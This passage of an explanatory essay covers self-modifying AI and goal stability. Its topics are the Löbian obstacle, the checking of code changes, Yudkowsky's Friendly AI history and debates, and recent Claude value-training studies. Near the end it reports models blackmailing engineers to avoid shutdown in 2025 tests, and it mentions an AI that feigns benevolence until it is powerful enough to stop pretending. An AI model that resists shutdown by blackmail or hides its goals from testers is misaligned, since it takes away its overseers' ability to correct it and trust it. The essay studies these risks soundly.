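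The parent could prove Safe(b) separately for each action b, but it would then be doing the successor's work in advance, contrary to the Vingean principle. It also cannot simply add to T the general claim that everything T proves is true, because T would then prove that any action is safe, including "release the poison gas".

This is the Löbian obstacle. Even if the successor is safe, and people examining both machines from outside can see that it is, the parent refuses to build it because T can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The same difficulty arises when the parent considers leaving itself unchanged. According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a MIRI workshop, most logical agents with a strict safety requirement want to destroy themselves because they can't prove that they will be safe in the future.

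Limits on computing power do not remove the obstacle. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem for agents that can search only for proofs up to a certain length. Critch assumed that a system could verify a proof with a second proof whose length grows in proportion to the first. The 2026 version requires only a polynomial bound on that length, so the second proof may be much longer.

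Other models of belief have the same problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives Löb's theorem for any agent that believes the consequences of its beliefs, believes that it has the beliefs it has, believes whatever its logic proves, and can form sentences about its own beliefs. If such an agent also believes that its beliefs are consistent, it will believe a contradiction. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this but give up some of the standard assumptions.

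### Ways round and what they cost

One workaround is to give the successor a weaker proof system. From a base system T₀, we can build T₁ by adding axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, then build T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve one that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. But the sequence ends at T₀, and each successor can prove less than its parent, even if it is faster and better at finding proofs. This makes the approach awkward for an AI that is supposed to keep improving.

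Herreshoff found an unending sequence of systems in which each can trust the next, a method known as "Marcello's waterfall". However, the agent has to change itself at every step and can't trust an exact copy of itself. The method also leads to the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to send a message but has no deadline. Today's version proves that tomorrow's version will make sure the message goes out, so it does nothing. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and no version ever sends the message. The workshop summary mentions a modified waterfall that avoids this.

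Another method, parametric polymorphism, represents the agent's position in the sequence as a variable with no specified value. The variable drops by one with each step into the future, so a parent and its successor can run the same code. This avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but the agent trusts a copy of itself only about later decisions. If it saw a copy facing the same present choice prove one option safe, it could not rely on that result.

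Most of these agents can't fully trust their own past reasoning either. Suppose an agent short on memory proves an important theorem and writes only the theorem in a notebook. A week later, it reads the note and concludes that it must have proved the theorem. By Löb's theorem, it generally can't infer from this that the theorem is true, so it has to find the proof again.

The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed letting an agent act on "I have proved φ" as it would act on φ, without adding the inference from one to the other to its logic. This solves the notebook problem. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), he found self-modification harder, because the first agent has to endorse every judgement the second might make. One of his solutions lets the second agent think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean putting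 some of its code off limits, but Yudkowsky's planned seed AI was supposed to be able to improve any part of itself.

### From proofs to probabilities

Löb's theorem is about proof, and an agent that reasons with probabilities may not need to prove that its successor is safe. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a reasoner might be able to trust itself if its conclusions were only estimates that later arguments could overturn.

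But probabilities have paradoxes of their own, such as the sentence "I give this sentence a probability below one half." If an agent that knows its own probabilities exactly gives the sentence 40 per cent, it can see that the sentence is true and should be certain of it, but if it gives 60 per cent, it can see that the sentence is false. One response is to let the agent know its probabilities only approximately. Paul Christiano developed such a system, but it turned out to have a probabilistic version of the procrastination paradox. MIRI also warned in its agenda that many of the logical obstacles carried over into early probabilistic systems.

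Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, looked for tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. They studied updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In one version, the agent chooses a complete plan for all situations at once and never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend only on its behaviour and not on how it thinks. But this helps little with the original problem, because the agent makes all its decisions in advance and has no later ones left to trust.

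The other version chooses one action at a time, which is closer to what a real agent could do, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. In the paper's example, an agent chooses twice between a green and a red button, and someone erases its memory in between. It receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other choice is green with probability q, its expected payoff is 10q dollars for pressing green and 5(1 − q) for pressing red. It therefore presses red whenever q is below one third, and may do so both times. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself to always press green.

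The paper first proved that this version tiles by assuming that such failures don't occur. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying, because the agent then trusts itself only by assuming that its decisions are good. They replaced the assumption with more specific ones, one of which is roughly that the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving a later choice to its future self as by fixing the best pair of actions now.

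The theorem shows only that the agent does not *strictly* prefer to modify itself, so it could still make a change that it considers equally good. The model also covers only modifications that force particular actions in particular situations, whereas a seed AI might redesign its whole method of choosing.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a 2026 research note, points out that the theorem assumes logical omniscience, meaning the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and so could work out its successor's actions from the successor's code. The note tries to remove this assumption with logical induction, which MIRI researchers introduced in 2016.

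A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and sets them so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Over time, it learns to largely trust its own later probabilities, because a trader could otherwise profit from predictable differences between its earlier and later prices.

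The 2026 note shows that if the agent misjudges the value of leaving a choice to its future self, the error in the final result is no larger than the misjudgment. If the agent learns enough and several further conditions hold, the average error per round tends to zero.

An average rate of serious mistakes that tends to zero is a weaker guarantee than the compounding calculation requires. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It never stops making mistakes, but its average falls from 10 per cent over the first 100 rounds to 0.1 per cent over the first million. This may be acceptable for an agent that can learn from each mistake, but if an AI destroys its own goal in round 4, a lower average later doesn't help. One version of the result also requires the agent to explore its environment, which would be dangerous if exploring included trying irreversible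 changes to itself.

### Checking each change separately

The parent can also require a proof for each change instead of trusting the successor's reasoning as a whole. Amin describes such a system in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026). A person or a language model proposes a change to a running program along with a proof, and a small, trusted checker accepts or rejects the change. In her working example, the program learns to treat a number at the front of a list as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The checker accepts this change because every calculation that worked before still gives the same answer. It rejects a change that would double all numerical results.

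The proposer can be far more intelligent than the checker, since finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. But somebody has to state in advance what each change must preserve. This is easy for a requirement like "existing calculations give the same answers" but hard for one like "the program still cares about people." If the system can also change its own rules for accepting changes, the problem of trust between successive systems comes back, and Amin lists the proof theory of repeated reflection among the open problems.

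*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic checker can accept all improvements and nothing else. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself, then performs better than the present program if rejected and no better if approved, so either verdict is wrong. The result holds even if the checker can toss coins and is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

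The proof rules out less than it seems to, because wrongly rejecting an improvement is not as bad as wrongly approving a harmful change. A checker that rejects everything it can't verify will miss some improvements, but it will never approve a harmful change if its standard of verification is sound. However, this caution makes the machine improve more slowly than a less careful rival, and Vinge expected those with that kind of disadvantage to lose out to competitors.

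Moser and colleagues also showed that a checker can be right about every change if it has to judge only a limited number of proposals by a test of limited length. But the test may not measure what its designers care about. Moser and colleagues constructed a series of updates in which the test score rises every time while the true quality falls. A machine could therefore pass a hundred consecutive checks and end up much worse than it began.

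*SAHOO* (2026) describes a more practical approach where developers measure how far each new version of a model has drifted from the initial one. Comparing each version only with the one before it could miss small changes that add up over many versions. These measurements can detect drift that shows up in the model's behaviour, but they don't predict what a more intelligent version would do in untested situations.

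### Keeping a goal and having the right one

A full solution would let people concentrate on the first machine in the series. If that machine had a good goal and could reliably recognize successors that shared the goal, nobody would need to inspect the hundredth version, which might be far beyond human understanding. The first version would still be simple enough for its programmers to study, and they could test it while they could still correct it.

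But the proof would work equally well for a bad goal. MIRI's agenda gives the example of a superintelligence that kidnaps people as test subjects in order to cure cancer. Its makers wanted a cure "without doing anything bad", but left that condition out of the goal. If the machine could verify its successors perfectly, they would go on kidnapping people.

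## What the change made possible for safety work, and what it left unsolved

An AI that could reliably pass its goals on to its successors would still need good goals to begin with, and people would have to supply them. Whether people have any reason to try depends on what they think they can know about the world after the Singularity.

If people can know nothing about what follows the Singularity, then, as Bostrom argued in 1998, they have no reason to try to make it better. They may still care about the years before it. Someone who enjoys ordinary life could try to delay the Singularity, and someone who expects a war fought with nanotechnology could try to hurry it, as the young Yudkowsky did. Everyone else can only hope, and a programmer with this view would have no reason to work on a machine's goals.

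In Yudkowsky's 2001 view, the same programmer has a great deal of work to do and a deadline for finishing it. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he wrote that anything people planned to do about Friendliness "has to be done before the point where transhumanity is reached". He thought a superhuman AI with the wrong goals would probably mean a total loss for humanity, even if its makers kept it in a basement with a text terminal and no internet connection.

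### The Institute's advice to AI developers

In April 2001 the Institute released its Guidelines on Friendly AI, a short set of recommendations for AI developers. *Creating Friendly AI* explained them at length. The fifth recommendation was to build an AI that could model how it came to exist and judge which of the causes were valid. The Institute also invited academics and futurists to comment on a draft of the long paper and, according to a notice on the Foresight Institute's site, was beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects.

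Because the Institute intended to build an AI that would surpass human intelligence, Yudkowsky wanted it to give the AI as much Friendliness as a mind of that intelligence could use or store for later. He asked less of commercial software companies. If a company seriously expected its AI to become superhuman one day, he advised it to add each part of the design one stage before the AI would need it, and to teach the AI the tenth of the moral content that would have nine tenths of the effect.

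An AI would need some features by the time it could resist changes to its goal, such as treating the written goal as a possibly mistaken description. After that, the programmers might not get another chance to add them. Yudkowsky thought no commercial system was likely to threaten humanity in 2001, but he wanted companies to avoid designs that would be hard to make safe later.

Yudkowsky hoped to hire a "Friendship Evangelist" to help other projects. This person would know all of the Institute's research on Friendliness but would not work on its AI, and so could sign other companies' confidentiality agreements. If one of those companies found itself in a hard takeoff, Yudkowsky wanted it to call the Evangelist. He wanted the Evangelist to tell nobody else, including him, because he feared that the news would start a worldwide panic. The Evangelist would therefore have been the only outside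 check on the company during the takeoff.

The Institute had no AI of its own to apply any of this to. After the journalist Declan McCullagh wrote about the Institute that month, Yudkowsky complained to him that people got angry with it for having no code when it was begging for the money to start writing some. Meanwhile, he said, it was doing what it could to make the Singularity safer. He thought there was a good chance that the government would interfere and spoil things. He added that he did not necessarily expect to succeed, but had chosen the actions with "the greatest available probability of success". The strict event horizon thesis would rule out comparing actions by their probability of success.

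### Why he opposed slowing down

If the work has to be finished before takeoff, the obvious way to get more time is to delay the takeoff. Eugene Leitl, who argued with Yudkowsky on a mailing list that April, wanted people to "just hold the horses until we're ready". Yudkowsky replied with a comparison between two policies. The first carries a 20 per cent risk of human extinction. The second has a 1 per cent chance of removing the risk altogether and a 99 per cent chance of raising it to 60 per cent. The total risk under the second policy is

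0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 0.60 = 59.4 per cent.

He thought people would still be drawn to the second policy, because they find any risk of extinction intolerable and so fail to distinguish a small risk from a large one.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that slowing down is like the second policy. To argue that it is, Yudkowsky relied mainly on the falling price of computing power. With more computing power, researchers need to understand less to build an AI, but he thought it didn't make the AI any easier to make Friendly. Anyone who could build an AI on an ordinary computer of 2001 would have to be so brilliant that they would probably also understand Friendliness. Some years later any good hacker might manage it, and eventually an AI might arise by accident. A delay would therefore pass the job to less and less able people. A ban would make this worse, because the researchers who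 obeyed it would be the careful ones.

This argument leaves out what people could learn during the delay. Once someone has found a workable theory of Friendliness, others can use it without being clever enough to invent it. The Institute's researchers, for example, published their work on the Löbian obstacle twelve years after *Creating Friendly AI*. If an AI built to the 2001 design had taken off in 2005, as Yudkowsky had once hoped, nobody would have known about that obstacle.

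Yudkowsky also opposed regulation, partly because nobody could check whether a project had complied. An inspector can check whether a self-copying device encrypts its blueprint, as one proposed rule for nanotechnology required, but not whether programmers were honest with themselves about what they taught an AI. He compared such a law to one requiring well-organised code, which programmers who didn't understand the idea would answer with code that only looked well organised. He preferred to trust that the most advanced projects would have the best researchers, who would be the most likely to get Friendliness right.

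He answered Vinge's argument that competition favours unsafe machines by estimating that Friendliness would take less than a tenth as many hours of programming as the rest of the AI. A careless project would then be only slightly faster than a careful one, and differences in money or talent would matter more.

But Yudkowsky made an exception for a world with enough computing power for developers to evolve an AI in simulation instead of designing it. Teaching it Friendliness would then take most of their effort, and any project that skipped this would beat those that didn't. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects in that world, but not a hundred. Suppose each project independently has a 95 per cent chance of teaching its AI Friendliness. The chance that all of them do so is about 60 per cent for ten projects and about 0.6 per cent for a hundred.

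The pause he planned for a self-improving AI had the same weakness. It would have to be shorter than the project's lead over its rivals, so the developers might have to restart the AI before they had finished checking it. The 2001 design could reduce the effort safety required, but developers still had no way to stop a competitor who ignored safety.

### Who would choose the values

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued that Yudkowsky had overlooked politics. The most powerful AIs would run on machines costing billions of dollars, and the corporations and governments that owned them would give the AIs values that served profit or military power. He thought the Guidelines would not prevent this because they left words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so the owners could define them as they liked. Hibbard wanted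 a public movement strong enough to bring in regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development.

In his reply, Yudkowsky denied that there was anything to fight over. He argued that someone who thought AIs simply do as they are told would not understand AI well enough to build an obedient one. Such a person might destroy the world but could not take it over, so people who fought about an AI's values were "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". Anyone who did know how to give an AI chosen values could give it values that represented humanity fairly, and he found it hard to believe they would want anything less.

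Yudkowsky had a point that ownership of an AI matters less if nobody can control what goals it ends up with. But he assumed that people with the skill to build a safe AI would also have good intentions, and he gave little reason to think so. He also assumed that fair values are as easy to give an AI as any others. If it is easier to make an AI pursue something narrow and measurable, such as a company's profits, the company might do that long before anyone could make an AI that served everybody.

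In his reply, he also questioned the Guidelines themselves, saying that he could not write any guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researcher understood the subject well enough to have written them from scratch. Hibbard answered that nobody had said regulation would be simple, and that governments already employ people to check the safety of nuclear power stations.

Hibbard's other main objection was about what values would guide the AI before it became superintelligent. According to *Creating Friendly AI*, the AI would eventually work out what Friendliness means by separating what all humans have in common from what varies between them. Only a superintelligence could do this. Yudkowsky conceded that the book was "confessedly incomplete". He thought a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the information reaching the AI's senses, and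 the computations it could perform. Until the AI matured, he would keep it from acting in the world, or let it do what its programmer told it.

Hibbard proposed starting with simple measures of human happiness and letting an AI develop them through learning, much as a baby first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles and grows more deeply attached as it learns about her. Yudkowsky objected that an AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, replied that such an AI would have to be worse than an ordinary person at telling a human being from a drawing.

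This reply confuses what an AI can recognise with what it wants. The AI might tell people from drawings well and still prefer the drawings, if its training had rewarded the shape of a smile. Hibbard's method could work only if the training made the AI care about the difference.

### What to aim at when people do not know

In 2001 Yudkowsky had left a superintelligence to decide much of what it should do. He expected it to act as a kind of operating system for the solar system, preventing murder and torture but otherwise letting people live as they liked. Without such a system, he thought, each new superintelligence would set its own rules, and sooner or later one would attack everyone else. But he insisted that programmers should not build this plan into the AI, because he might be wrong about the facts that made it seem necessary.

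Yudkowsky (2004) gave a more definite answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He began with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he said but has not helped him. In the sense that matters, Fred wants what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

The proposal extends this idea from one man to the whole human species. The AI would try to work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and had become more like the people they wish they were, after growing up together for longer. It would then act on those wishes where they agreed. Yudkowsky named three things that could make a wish a poor guide:

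- **Spread:** the prediction is uncertain. For example, Fred might or might not want a banana tomorrow.
- **Muddle:** the person's wishes conflict. Fred would complain if he got the banana and also if he didn't.
- **Distance:** the wish would be hard to explain to the person as he is now.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to weigh how strong and clear people's preferences were, rather than just count votes. A slight, confused preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. The AI would also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. His example was an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive today could follow. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing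 cheesecakes.

Here he used Vinge's claim about comprehension. If the AI extrapolated people far enough, it would arrive at beings too powerful and strange for people today to understand. It would consider what those beings wanted, but the harder their wishes were to explain, the less it could act on them. Human ignorance therefore limits what the AI may do, but it is no reason to leave the AI's goals to chance.

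If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the design was meant to "fail visibly and safely". A young AI would call a programmer, suspend its work or shut down rather than guess.

Hibbard doubted that the wishes would converge, because people would want different things in each of the many possible futures. This is a strong objection to a detailed plan for the future but a weaker one to a few prohibitions. Yudkowsky pointed out that Fred need not have heard of the solar system to object to an AI that turns it into paperclips, and presumably nearly everyone else would object too.

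Hibbard's objection about competitors is harder to answer, because an AI that shuts down safely does nothing to stop Google, IBM or the American Department of Defense from building another. Hibbard also expected the government to take over any small group that came close to succeeding. He cited the case of George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee. After Davida tried to patent an encryption device in 1977, the government forbade him to publicise his work.

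Hibbard also raised a mathematical objection. By 2005 the Institute planned to prove that an AI's main goal would never change, and he thought Gödel's incompleteness theorem made this impossible. He relied on an argument by the physicist Roger Penrose, which most logicians reject, that any machine based on a consistent formal system must be less capable than a person. But he was right to expect the theorem to cause trouble. In 2004 Yudkowsky had called the problem of keeping a goal fixed through self-modification relatively straightforward in theory, but the Institute's researchers later spent years on a form of it that follows from Löb's theorem.

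### From a good outcome to a known aim

Yudkowsky soon stopped recommending his first design. When he announced his chapter on AI and global risk, which contains the chess example, he asked people who had linked to *Creating Friendly AI* to link to the chapter instead. He later described everything he had written in or before 2002 as completely obsolete. That includes the 2001 design and both essays in which he argued that people should leave an AI's goals alone.

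He still argued that an AI would usually preserve its goals, and believed that people could therefore influence what came after the Singularity. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a short statement of the Institute's position, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues wrote that intervening would be pointless if the outcome were already determined. But they conceded that nobody can guarantee the final result of an agent's actions in the world, and hoped instead for a guarantee about what it is trying to do. An engineer who reads Deep Blue's code can't tell whether it will beat Kasparov, but she may be able to see that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones.

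They treated the two cases differently because an agent can recover from a failed plan by trying another, but may not recover from a bad change to its own goals. They imagined an AI that makes a million successive changes to its code. If the risks are independent and the total is to stay below 1 per cent, each change can have no more than about a one in 100 million chance of ruining the AI's goals. Achieving this would be somewhat easier because a computer chip is far more predictable than the world outside it.

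Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would leave unsettled two of the three conditions for predicting a good result. The agent might fail to get what it aims at, or it might succeed and do harm that its aim did not rule out. In the 2010 paper's example of the second problem, an AI programmed with the accepted moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that an AI should instead do what its makers would have told it to do if they had known more and thought more, which is the main idea of the 2004 proposal.

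They also took competition more seriously than Yudkowsky had in 2001. They wanted research on how countries could avoid an arms race, which the developer most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win. They did not recommend a treaty to restrict AI, because they thought AI's benefits would tempt countries to break it.

Much of this depended on a hard takeoff. In a conversation published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), its co-founder Holden Karnofsky told the investor Jaan Tallinn that the Institute's work would be relevant only if the takeoff happened as the Institute envisioned. That is too strong, since people would need to choose good goals even for an AI that improved slowly. But they could observe and correct its mistakes along the way, so they would have less need to get everything right beforehand.

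### Whether trained values carry over

The designers of 2001 expected to write an AI's goals into its code. Developers of today's most capable AI systems instead train them, and hope that the values they learn will also guide them in situations the training did not cover. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes in detail the values and behaviour it intends for Claude in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), and says that the document plays a crucial role in training.

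In 2025, researchers placed models from several companies in fictional situations, and some of the models departed so far from such intentions that they blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) then compared ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models.

They first trained a model on examples of good behaviour in situations like the test. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a short article on the results, this reduced the rate of blackmail only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the ethical reasoning behind the good behaviour, the rate fell to 3 per cent.

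In another experiment, the model was trained on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. These did not resemble the test at all, but three million tokens (words or parts of words) of them improved the model as much as 85 million tokens of examples that imitated the test. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on cases like the test raised a model's score on that test but not in separate audits of its behaviour. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the misbehaviour to less than a third, although this material had nothing to do with the test situation.

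These results support Yudkowsky's 2001 proposal that an AI should learn the reasons for its programmers' moral judgements so that it can apply them to new cases. But the researchers measured the models' behaviour, which doesn't establish what goals the models had.

Before the usual training in good behaviour, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed the values each model was supposed to have. Two models could then receive identical training in good behaviour and end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. The method gives developers more influence over a model's values, and the researchers used it to reduce misbehaviour substantially. The result also means that good examples alone do not determine what a model learns from them. For example, one model might learn to refuse a dangerous request because people could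 get hurt, and another because its maker could get sued.

None of these experiments tests whether a goal would survive an AI's redesign of itself. According to the argument for goal stability, an AI keeps its goals because it uses them to judge each proposed change. In these experiments, people, not the model, choose the changes. Developers can therefore repair bad values that a model would have kept if it had controlled its own training. They can also accidentally damage good values while training the model to do something else.

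### Self-improvement with people in the loop

AI has begun to take part in its own development. The constitution by Askell and colleagues lists several Claude models as authors, so earlier models helped write a document that shapes the training of later ones.

Suppose that AI also did enough of the research to double the pace at which models improve. This would be the kind of feedback loop Good described, but it would run through a company. In 2001 Yudkowsky told designers to prepare for an AI that might rewrite itself beyond human control within hours. At twice the earlier pace, a year's progress would take six months, and people could still use that time to test a model, retrain it or decide not to release it, so they would not have to settle everything in the first version. If the pace doubled again, they would have only three months and might depend on AI for more of the checking. The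 values of the present models would then affect the next ones, because a model that did not value safety could test its successor poorly.

A slower takeoff also gives competition more time to take effect. Several companies now release one model after another, so customers can compare them and choose the most capable, as Vinge expected.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think people can safely correct a superintelligence gradually. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for an international treaty that would stop every country from developing one and control the computing power needed to train it. In 2001, Yudkowsky dismissed such proposals because they assumed humanity could act together. He has since become much more pessimistic about what will happen if humanity doesn't.

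The calculation he gave Leitl in 2001 shows why this matters. He assumed that going ahead carried a 20 per cent risk and that a failed attempt to stop would triple it. Now suppose that going ahead carries a 99 per cent risk. A failed ban can hardly make things worse, and an attempt with even a 1 per cent chance of removing the danger lowers the total risk to about 98 per cent. The reasoning he used against a ban now favours attempting one, even if it will probably fail.

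People who expect gradual correction to work think going ahead is much less risky, so in their view a failed ban could still do a lot of harm. They have more reason to ask for tests before each release, better security at AI companies and the power to withdraw a model that goes wrong. Hibbard had already argued in 2003 that AI should be allowed but regulated.

The two sides disagree most about whether a dangerous fault would become visible while people could still correct it. The reduction in blackmail is evidence that developers can find a fault and largely remove it, but they knew about this one because the models had blackmailed people in a test. The 2010 paper warned of an AI that imitates benevolence until it is powerful enough to stop pretending. Such an AI would have passed the test the first time, so nobody would have tried to retrain it.
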